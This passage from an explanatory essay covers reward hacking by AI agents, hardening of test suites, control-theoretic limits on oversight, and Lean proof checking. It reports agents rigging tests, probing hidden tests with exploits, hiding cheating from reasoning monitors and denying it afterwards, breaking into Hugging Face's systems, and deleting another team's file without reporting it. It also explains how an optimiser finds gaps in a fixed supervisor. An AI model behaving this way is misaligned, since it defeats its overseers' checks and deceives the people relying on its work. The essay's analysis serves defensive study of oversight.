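The errors discussed so far were random, and a search could exploit them only by trying more candidates. But an agent that can write to the test folder can choose the error. One command may make every test pass, and it takes the same effort however hard the task is. Honest work takes more effort on harder tasks, so we would expect more cheating on them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models that behave well on standard tasks may start reward hacking on harder versions.

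Simulated evolution ran into this problem early. In *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization*, Powers, Pell and Bongard describe virtual robots that score points for the height they reach. Instead of jumping, the robots may find movements that make the simulated physics unstable and fling their body parts into the air. A programmer can patch that simulation, but a physical robot with the same score could climb a building or get itself hit by a car. Rogero recalls a similar case in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but instead hovered in front of it, which fooled the human observer. The observer presumably understood what grabbing was, but she couldn't see the claw from the side.

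Those searches exploited a simulator without any understanding that they were doing so. Recent agents can target the measuring process deliberately, or at least with a plan. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test sets, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

An optimiser can also change the thing being measured without altering the measuring instrument. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually altered the user's tastes, and found that even this simple set-up could produce the strong form of Goodhart's law. A test on recorded data would miss this effect, because the recorded users' tastes can't respond to the suggestions.

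### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

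Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Even the lowest rate matters, because agents encounter opportunities to cheat all day long. An agent that had 100 of them a day, with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating each time, would cheat at least once on more than half of all days.

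These percentages depend on both the model and the test. CheatBench, another benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives much higher ones. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, the next lowest was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. A company can't tell from either benchmark how often its own agent will cheat on its own tests.

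An agent's surroundings also matter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, using a task very close to the running example. Each agent got a programming problem and a visible test file in which one expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed one test. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it rigged its code or the test file to make the faulty test pass.

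Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when it was left out. The sentence only described the scoring rule, and the rule against cheating remained in place.

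When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents read acceptance as permission, but the record also showed them code that passed, and most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

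When a test runner in a team of agents passes a bad program, that verdict becomes part of what the other agents learn from.

### Whether models know that they are cheating

If agents cheated because they misunderstood the task, better understanding would give them better aims, and the problem would shrink as models improved.

For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI, Britain's state-run institute for testing AI, had models from OpenAI and Anthropic look for a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system within set rules. All five models tried to break the rules in some runs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they didn't reliably admit it, and they described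 the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

So there may be some real misunderstanding, but AISI also found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took it. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) likewise concludes that models take shortcuts "not because they're confused about what they're supposed to do". In an experiment that Rogero describes, researchers trained OpenAI's model o3 on a set of facts about what its users wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 mostly sided with the grader, and did so more as training went on.

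A few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that an agent which understands the aim will pursue it, but they don't show that understanding makes no difference on average. The evidence on that is mixed. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. Among the studies Rogero compares, two found more reward hacking in more capable models, though each found an exception in one model family. Zhao and colleagues found less reward hacking in more capable models. AISI's explanation is that the details of training matter a lot, which would also fit how Claude Opus 5.5 behaved in Vaid's experiments.

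Reminding models of a rule they may already know sometimes helps, according to a CheatBench researcher whom IT Brew interviewed. But in a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and after "Please do not cheat." A request to use only methods the task's designer intended raised the rate to 95%.

### Hardening the score

Some people infer from this that a supervisor has to understand the aim. Their argument has three premises: a fixed score always leaves out part of the aim, a strong enough optimiser will find the missing part, and only a supervisor that understands the aim will notice. The first is false where someone can write an exact specification, but it's hard to deny for most software. Whether the second holds depends on the errors, as the table of glitches shows. People who would rather make the score harder to exploit mainly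 dispute the third, since a mechanical check can detect a good deal.

They can also point out that understanding doesn't remove noise. A human judge whose errors have the same spread as the test suite's would leave the engineer with the same 2.3 out of 4.6. Powers and colleagues replaced the score with simulated human judges, who compared candidates two at a time. With perfect judges, the search did as well as it did with the real score, or better, in most cases. When the judges were right 95% of the time, it did significantly worse in 34% of the combinations of method and problem.

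**Hidden tests** are the obvious remedy for the software agent. In the worked example, the winning version had an average error of 2.3 on the visible suite because the search selected for that error. A second suite with independent errors played no part in the selection, so its error on the same version averages zero, and the version scores about 2.3 on it. The engineer can see the gap between the two scores. Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests to catch the compiler built on a table of memorised inputs.

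The protection lasts only while the agent learns nothing from the hidden suite. If the engineer sends the code back each time with the message "hidden tests failed", the hidden suite becomes part of the measured objective after a few hundred rounds. The agent may also try to uncover the tests itself. Rogero reports that in June 2026 METR found GPT-5.6 Sol putting exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Hidden tests may also add little to other checks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model reading the code caught unambiguous cheating very well, and that held-out tests brought only minimal improvement.

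**Averaging several measures** reduces noise if their errors are independent. If the engineer averages four suites that are each as noisy as the original, the top-scoring of 1,000 versions has a true value of about 2.9 instead of 2.3, out of a possible 3.24. But if all four run on a machine the agent controls, one change to that machine can corrupt every score. One very large error can also distort the average, so it is safer to cap each measure or require a pass on every one.

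Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic outcome in their theorems. A test count is already bounded, since no program can pass more than 100% of the tests. This doesn't help much with the software agent, because a rigged program can get full marks just as a genuine one can. In Vaid's task, correct code always failed the faulty test, so every program with full marks was wrong.

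**Limited optimisation** means stopping before the peak. With the glitches in the table, the engineer would do best to stop near 100 versions. But the peak shows up only in the true value, which she can't see, so she would have to examine samples by hand to find it. Limits also don't stop an agent that cheats straight away. Vaid's agents had at most 20 tool calls each, which was enough for them to cheat.

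Developers who train language models often use a different limit, a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the original's. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that behaves normally in 999 jobs and earns a bogus million points in the thousandth has hardly changed on average, but its average score has risen by a thousand. A stricter measure called chi-squared divergence prevents this failure, according to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. However, the new model then can't do anything the old one almost never did, so the old one must already be quite capable.

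Random audits catch frequent cheating much better than rare cheating. Suppose the engineer reads a random 50 of every 1,000 programs the agent delivers. If it cheats as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in Gray Swan's test, she'll know after reading the first few. If it cheats in 0.8% of deliveries, about eight of the thousand are bad, and she has only a one-in-three chance of reading any of them.

Audits can also deter cheating, though the evidence is modest. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Penalties during training carry a risk, since Rogero reports that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning may keep cheating and hide the intention. An audit's speed seems to matter more than its severity. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172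 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and warning the team before then.

For the software agent, the engineer would probably combine these measures. She would put the tests where the agent can't write to them, keep a hidden suite and report its results rarely, and read a random sample of the code. Once set up, most of this runs without any understanding, so the third premise is too strong as a claim about each decision, but it is much more plausible as a claim about repairs. When an audit turns up a trick that none of the checks caught, the test runner will keep accepting it until someone recognises that it defeats the purpose of the software, works out how it got through and writes a new test.

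## What a regulator must sense, store and be able to do

The test runner can only accept code or block it, while an agent can go wrong in many ways. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within bounds, helps show when such a mismatch matters. Control theorists call the supervisor a regulator or controller, and whatever pushes the system off course a disturbance. They measure in bits how much a regulator must find out about the system and how many different responses it must have. Intelligence doesn't appear in these calculations, although many people read one well-known theorem as showing that a regulator needs it.

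### Eight disturbances and two responses

Suppose a room is too warm by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, and its cooler is either off or on. Turning the cooler on lowers the temperature by exactly 4 degrees. The table shows how many degrees too warm the room ends up, with negative numbers meaning too cold.

| Degrees too warm at the start | Result with cooler off | Result with cooler on |
|---|---|---|
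| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |

A good policy is to leave the cooler off in the first four rows and turn it on in the last four. The room then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm, so eight disturbances lead to four outcomes. No policy can produce fewer. All the entries within a column are different, so a regulator that responds the same way to two disturbances gets two different outcomes. Any one outcome can therefore occur in at most two rows, once with the cooler off and once with it on, so eight rows must produce at least four outcomes.

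Variety is the number of these possibilities, measured in bits. Eight disturbances are 3 bits and two responses are 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. To bring the room to the same temperature every time, the cooler would need eight settings, or 3 bits. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the general rule, called the law of requisite variety, in the 1950s. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

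The law applies only to the number of different outcomes, not to how good they are. A cooler that removed 1 degree instead of 4 could also reduce the eight disturbances to four outcomes, but those outcomes would be 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees too warm.

The condition on the columns is often false in practice. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts a further term for buffering, which is variety that disappears without any response from the regulator, as when thick walls even out the weather. It also warns that a stronger law is often cited, under which a regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, but that this doesn't hold in general. A bacterium, for example, can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

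Some responses also produce the same outcome for many different disturbances. A fuse can only melt, but melting cuts the current whatever caused the overcurrent. Restoring yesterday's backup undoes many kinds of damage to a database. In the table, such a response would be a column with the same entry in every row. It is very useful to a supervisor with few options, as long as the outcome is acceptable, which cutting the current would not be in a heart pump.

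### What looking first is worth

A regulator must also find out which response to use. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much this information can achieve. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to specify its state. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, and a closed-loop controller looks first. The limit is

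ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that any of its actions could remove without measuring the system's state. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is the number of bits that the controller's state carries about the system's. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

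Their simplest example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, like a switch, so its entropy is one bit. The controller can leave the switch alone or flip it. Neither action reduces the entropy if the controller hasn't measured the switch's state, because flipping a switch in a random position leaves it in a random position. If the controller first copies the state, it has one bit of information. It can then leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, so the switch always ends at 0. This removes one bit of entropy, the most the limit allows.

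Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, repeat the example with an unreliable sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits, and in 10% of cases the switch ends at 1. That leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the controller has again removed as many bits as the sensor supplied. A sensor that is wrong half the time is useless. One that is always wrong carries as much information as a perfect one, and the switch always ends at 1. By the entropy measure this is perfect control, though it's a disaster if 1 means a valve is open when it should be shut.

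With one more action, "set to 0", the controller would need no sensor. Responses like fuses and backups therefore reduce the need for sensing as well as for variety. In other systems, the controller needs a constant supply of information. If uncertainty about the state at least doubles at every step, whichever action the controller takes, the controller must receive at least one bit per step to keep that uncertainty from growing. No amount of intelligence can make up for a sensor that delivers less.

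The same limit applies to an engineer who reads 50 of every 1,000 programs an agent delivers. If the flaws are independent, reading those 50 doesn't tell her which of the other 950 are flawed. The best she can do for the 950 is something she could have done without reading any programs, such as running them all in a sealed environment. Reading the 50 more intelligently would not change this.

She may not need many bits, however. Whether a program is acceptable is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, and only about 0.07 bits on average if 0.8% of programs are bad. But the limit does not include the work of extracting that answer from thousands of lines of code.

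When the information arrives also matters. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. A centre in its brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. The nervous system usually does better, because it senses cold air at the skin and reacts before the blood temperature falls. Regulation triggered by errors can never be perfect, because an error must occur first. A test runner likewise reacts only once faulty code exists, whereas a program that reads the agent's commands can sometimes stop the cause.

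### Hunting with a one-bit sensor

A regulator can even work with a sensor that reports only "good" or "bad". Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes "regulation by vetoer", in which the regulator keeps changing while the outcome is bad and stops when it is good. A selector in a telephone exchange of the time worked this way, trying one line after another until it reached a free one.

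Suppose the cooler had eight settings, from 0 to 7 degrees of cooling, and a light that came on only when the room was at the right temperature. Trying the settings in order would take 4.5 attempts on average, and picking one at random each time would take 8. When the cooler stops, its setting shows how warm the room was to begin with. A series of yes-or-no signals has therefore given the cooler the 3 bits that the law requires, though it has no representation of heat.

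The coding agent and its tests form a similar pair. The tests veto every version that fails and the agent keeps revising, so the process can settle only on a version that passes, including one that passes by cheating. Regulation by veto also allows bad outcomes during the search, which is acceptable when the outcome is an engaged telephone line but not when it is an overheating reactor.

### Whether a good regulator must be a model

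Conant and Ashby's paper has a famous title, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If "model" had its usual sense, every supervisor would need at least part of understanding. People still use the title that way. Chin and colleagues, for example, cite the paper for the claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment it is manipulating.

In the proof, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes turned the cooler on when the room was 5 degrees too warm and sometimes left it off. The room would end up sometimes 1 degree too warm and sometimes 5. Always choosing whichever of these results was more common overall would make the outcomes more uneven, which would lower their entropy, so the regulator wasn't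 optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a given state only between responses that lead to the same outcome, and this variation has no benefit. Without it, the response is a fixed function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

For the cooler, the "model" is the list off, off, off, off, on, on, on, on. It is a rule for choosing responses, and it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone opened a window. Even a regulator that always gives the same response can have a "model" in this sense, because a constant is a function. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that an optimal regulator need not be a model, but they regard the exceptions as unnecessarily complicated. "Good" means only that the outcome has low entropy, which makes it predictable, so a heating system that reliably kept a house at freezing point would count as good.

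Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't strictly establish what their paper's title claims, and note that John Baez and John Wentworth had already pointed this out in blog posts. One of Wentworth's objections is that the regulator in the proof is given the complete state of the system, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

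Wentworth also proposed a repair in which the regulator gets its information in two stages. It first receives data about the system but can keep only a summary. It then learns which task it faces and has to choose its response using only the summary and the task.

A program might read the coding agent's logs all day, delete them at night and answer one question from its notes the next morning. One bit of notes is enough if the question is always whether the agent touched the test folder, but if it could be any question about what the agent did, the notes must preserve everything in the logs that bears on any possible answer. Wentworth's version assumes that the program always responds optimally and keeps as little as it can. It also assumes that whenever two sets of data support different conclusions about the system, the best response differs in at least one task. The notes must then be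 equivalent to a full list of the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the data.

This deserves to be called a model, and it is necessary because the supervisor has a range of tasks, much as in the theorems about agents with many goals. A supervisor with one narrow job can do without it. Real supervisors are not optimal and do not keep such minimal notes, but it seems plausible that a supervisor that may have to answer almost any question about a system needs something close to a model of it.

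Virgo and colleagues instead change what "having a model" means. They count a regulator as good if there is some set of acceptable combined states of regulator and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 20.5 degrees when the heating is on and between 19.5 and 21 when it is off. An observer can describe the position of the switch as a belief about which of these ranges the room is in. The belief stays true, and it changes consistently as the thermostat responds to its sensor.

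Their theorem shows that an observer can attribute such beliefs to every good regulator, even a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial, and contrast the doorstop with a detective, who rules out suspects as clues come in. They also insist that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator. In this sense "every good regulator has a model" is true, but it sets no minimum on what a supervisor must be able to do.

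In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) reaches a stronger but only probabilistic conclusion. He compares the length of the shortest program that reproduces the system's output when the regulator is on and when it is off. If we assume that short programs are more probable than long ones, then the more the regulator shortens this program, the less likely it is that the regulator and the system share little information. There are exceptions, such as a fuse, which reduces a motor's complicated behaviour to nothing but carries hardly any information about the motor.

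### Whether variety dooms human oversight

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, use Ashby's law to argue that unaided human oversight of AI agents "fails mathematically, not managerially". They reason that an overseer must match the variety of what it oversees, but the agents' variety grows combinatorially with their number, tools and autonomy, while the human mind's variety stays fixed.

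Their first condition is H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. But the right-hand side is the mutual information between the agents' behaviour and the oversight system, which cannot exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore satisfies the condition, even one that never acts, for which both sides are zero. Their second condition, that human variety multiplied by the gain from tools must at least equal the agents' variety, can fail, but it is the strong version of Ashby's law, which ignores buffering.

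A regulator needs to respond only to variety that affects the outcome it protects. Suppose an agent can issue 1,024 different commands, which is 10 bits of variety, and an engineer wants to protect the customer database. If 1,016 of the commands leave the database unchanged and the other eight damage it in eight different ways, there are nine possible outcomes, or about 3.2 bits. If she withdraws the agent's permission to change the database before it starts, every command leaves the database unchanged and the variety of outcomes is zero. That takes a single decision, and she doesn't need to respond to any of the agent's commands. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who controls a herd without controlling each sheep at all times.

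Telukunta and colleagues allow for this. Their list of controls includes restricting an agent's tools, which they classify as reducing variety, and they say only that *unaided* oversight fails. They recommend building better oversight systems around people.

Removing options also prevents useful actions, since an agent that can't change the database can't repair it either. Chin and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which rules that control a subordinate system also reduce its ability to deal with the unexpected. If the agent's job is to update the database, the engineer can't forbid all changes. She needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and the limit on information applies again.

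Speed is also a difficulty. Chin and colleagues point out that a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would be useless however powerful the heating was. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues similarly against relying on a single audit, because the agents keep choosing new paths. It describes this use of Ashby's law as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", which seems right. The argument also applies to non-human auditors, because a program that ran only once would have the same problem.

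Requisite variety is thus a good argument against having a person respond to each action of a fast agent, but a much weaker one against having a person decide in advance what the agent can do.

### Disturbances that search for a gap

The comparison with room temperature makes the supervisor's job look easier than it is in one important way. Touchette and Lloyd, like Conant and Ashby, take the probabilities of the system's states as given, though Conant and Ashby let them change slowly, in which case the regulator has to change too. This assumption suits weather, which doesn't depend on the thermostat, but not an optimiser, whose next move may depend on what the regulator has just let through.

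Suppose a regulator has the right response to 1,023 out of 1,024 disturbances. If disturbances arrive at random, it fails about 0.1% of the time. An optimiser that scores higher when the regulator fails can try the disturbances one after another. It will find the exception after about 512 attempts on average, and can then use it every time. The failure rate rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, although the regulator has not changed. If near misses also earn a slightly higher score, the search will probably be much quicker.

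Past behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how much variety a supervisor must deal with. An agent that has done the same harmless thing 10,000 times shows almost no variety, but it may have had a thousand other options. The supervisor should count every option the optimiser has, including the improbable ones.

This strengthens the case for removing options, because an optimiser can't find a command that doesn't exist. But whoever removes them has to know what they are. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on components that weren't connected to its output, an influence that a designer would probably not have listed in a table of disturbances. Broad restrictions are therefore safer than lists of forbidden options. Unplugging the network cable, for example, blocks even the websites that nobody thought to forbid.

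Limited attempts, withheld results and random inspections make this search harder, just as they help to protect a test suite, and a simple device can apply all of them. They work less well against an optimiser with a good model of its supervisor, because the optimiser might work out the exception in advance and succeed at the first attempt. A supervisor that never changes is then vulnerable, so something has to keep improving it. The situation becomes what Ashby treated as a game, in which disturbance and response take turns.

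### Tumours and selfish genes

Animals' bodies contain supervisors of this kind. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and a cell with a mutation that makes it divide faster leaves more descendants. Natural selection inside the body therefore favours tumours. Yet most people live for decades without a dangerous tumour, even though these supervisors don't understand what a tumour is.

Part of the defence is a protein called p53, which cells make from the gene *TP53*. DNA damage and some kinds of abnormal growth activate it. It can then pause the cell's division, stop it permanently or make the cell destroy itself. Cell death is another response with the same entry in every row, because a dead cell can't grow into a tumour whatever was wrong with it. The defence therefore works without any record of which mutation occurred.

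Abegglen and colleagues (2015) estimated that about 5% of captive elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25% of people, even though elephants live for decades and have far more cells that could become cancerous. They also found that elephants have 20 copies of *TP53*, while humans have one. When they exposed white blood cells to radiation, about 15% of the elephant cells destroyed themselves, compared with 7% of cells from healthy people and under 3% from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome. People with this syndrome usually inherit a faulty *TP53* gene and have a very high risk of cancer.

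A comparison between species can't prove that the extra copies are the reason, and most of the copies are incomplete. But Sulak and colleagues (2016) found that several are active and help make elephant cells sensitive to DNA damage. More suppression also has a drawback. Tyner and colleagues (2002) found that mice with overactive p53 had fewer tumours but aged early.

This defence often fails because selection acts on the supervisor too. A cell that has lost its p53 can survive damage that would otherwise have killed it, so its descendants spread. Roughly half of human cancers have a mutated *TP53*. Losing p53 in this way is similar to a coding agent editing its tests. Protection is also weakest in old age, presumably because natural selection does little to preserve defences that matter only after an animal has reproduced.

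Genes can also spread at the body's expense by reaching more than their usual share of offspring. Normally each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an even chance of reaching a given child. A stretch of mouse chromosome called the t haplotype can reach 90% or more of a male's offspring, because it impairs the sperm that don't carry it. But many males that inherit two copies are sterile, and others die as embryos. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the rest of the genome to a "parliament of genes". Genes elsewhere lose out when a stretch like this harms the body they share, so any mutation that suppresses it tends to spread.

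Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this idea with mathematical models and simulations. The more a distorter harmed the individual, the more likely it was to be worth suppressing, and the faster its suppressors spread. Selection among distorters favoured stronger ones, which did more harm and so were more likely to be suppressed. The many genes with a common interest generally prevailed over small groups of distorters, even sophisticated ones, although no gene in the models represented the organism's welfare.

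The parliament has weaknesses too. A distorter that does little harm may persist because suppressing it would do more harm than it prevents. Suppression also requires a suitable mutation, and the t haplotype still circulates among wild mice. This defence depends on most genes losing when one of them cheats. Agents have no such common interest when they gain by copying a teammate's cheat, as they did in Vaid's experiments. The defence may also be less reliable than living species suggest, because any lineage in which a suppressor arose too late may have died out.

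## Checking an answer without being able to find it

A supervisor may need only one bit to accept or reject an answer, and getting that bit sometimes takes little work even when the answer was very hard to find. For example, someone could factorise 8,633 by dividing it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the 24th prime, 89. To check the answer, she only has to multiply 89 by 97. If the factors had 20 digits each, the same search would take more than 10^17 divisions, but the check would still be one multiplication.

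This check works the same way whether the factors came from an expert or a lucky guess. Computer scientists call the party that makes and defends a claim the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. With a good enough check, the verifier can be far weaker than the prover and doesn't have to trust it.

### What a proof checker tests

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Finding one may take centuries, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. It treats a statement as a type, a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type.

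The slide talk *Lean*, by the language's chief architect Leonardo de Moura, uses the statement that 3 is odd as an example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, so a proof consists of a value of k and evidence that the equation holds. Lean accepts the proof with k = 1, which gives 3 = 3, and rejects it with k = 2, which gives 3 = 5.

A small program called the kernel makes this decision. It checks that a finished proof has the type the statement requires, but it doesn't look for proofs. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel, including code that language models write, "untrusted search". If the kernel is sound, a mistake in the search wastes time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

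Kernels are software too, and Lean has had a bug that undermined this guarantee. The main protection is to run several kernels that different people wrote. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists one in C++, two in Rust and one in Lean itself, and anyone can add another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This is practical only because a kernel is small enough for people to write several versions, which a large language model is not.

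### Proofs too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleeping. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean reported that its checker had accepted the proof. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that he did not yet understand the proof, but that the computer was "way pickier than I am". Mathematicians therefore had excellent evidence that the theorem was true before any of them fully understood why.

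Claude's proof on the invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic posted on 2 December, is much shorter. A Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on such a space, roughly a transformation that stretches nothing by more than a fixed factor, maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), the paper is five pages long and the Lean version has 3,640 lines. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) records that the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version independently and that three kernels accepted it. The audit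 also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because a prover could otherwise cheat by assuming whatever it needed.

CafeF notes that Per Enflo and C. W. Neville posted drafts in 2023 that reached the opposite conclusion, and that Claude's paper doesn't identify their mistakes. The kernels don't identify them either, since they can establish that a theorem holds without explaining what was wrong with an argument against it.

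Checking a proof takes some resources, though not intellectual ones. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, describes how he checked Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at Anthropic's request. He first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in principle delete his files. He then ran out of memory, and could finish the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Smaller proofs don't need such a machine.

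### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Buzzard had to read the statement himself because the kernel checks only whether a proof is valid for the given statement, not whether that statement is the one people wanted proved. His blog post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

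That slip would do little damage, because a false statement has no proof and the prover would fail. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. The course notes from VIASM (2026) warn about theorems whose conditions may be impossible to satisfy. For example, "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. A system rewarded for each proof the kernel accepts is pushed towards statements like this. The formal statement is then a measured objective, and Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to a test suite. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls the match between a formal statement and what the mathematician meant "faithfulness".

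In the invariant subspace problem, one definition can determine whether a result is new. By the 1980s, mathematicians had found operators without invariant subspaces on some Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. If the formal statement had required only a Banach space, Claude would have proved something already known. CafeF reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no automated check confirms that the formal statement matches the famous problem. Go Check Yourself traced the definitions and confirmed that the space is a Hilbert space.

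Tracing the definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it can still be a lot. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He regards the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence against errors that would have made the theorem false, because a false theorem could not have been proved, but it is much weaker evidence against errors that made the theorem easier to prove.

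It helps if someone other than the prover has already written the statement to be proved. Mathlib, a large community library for Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The code for several other results from autumn 2026 did not cover everything that was claimed. In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that the unformalised results could contain problems, and it soon withdrew three of these over a sign error. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's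 main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the code covers only one of its corollaries.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, has a different gap. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, so there may be two separate proofs, and the kernel has checked only the Lean one.

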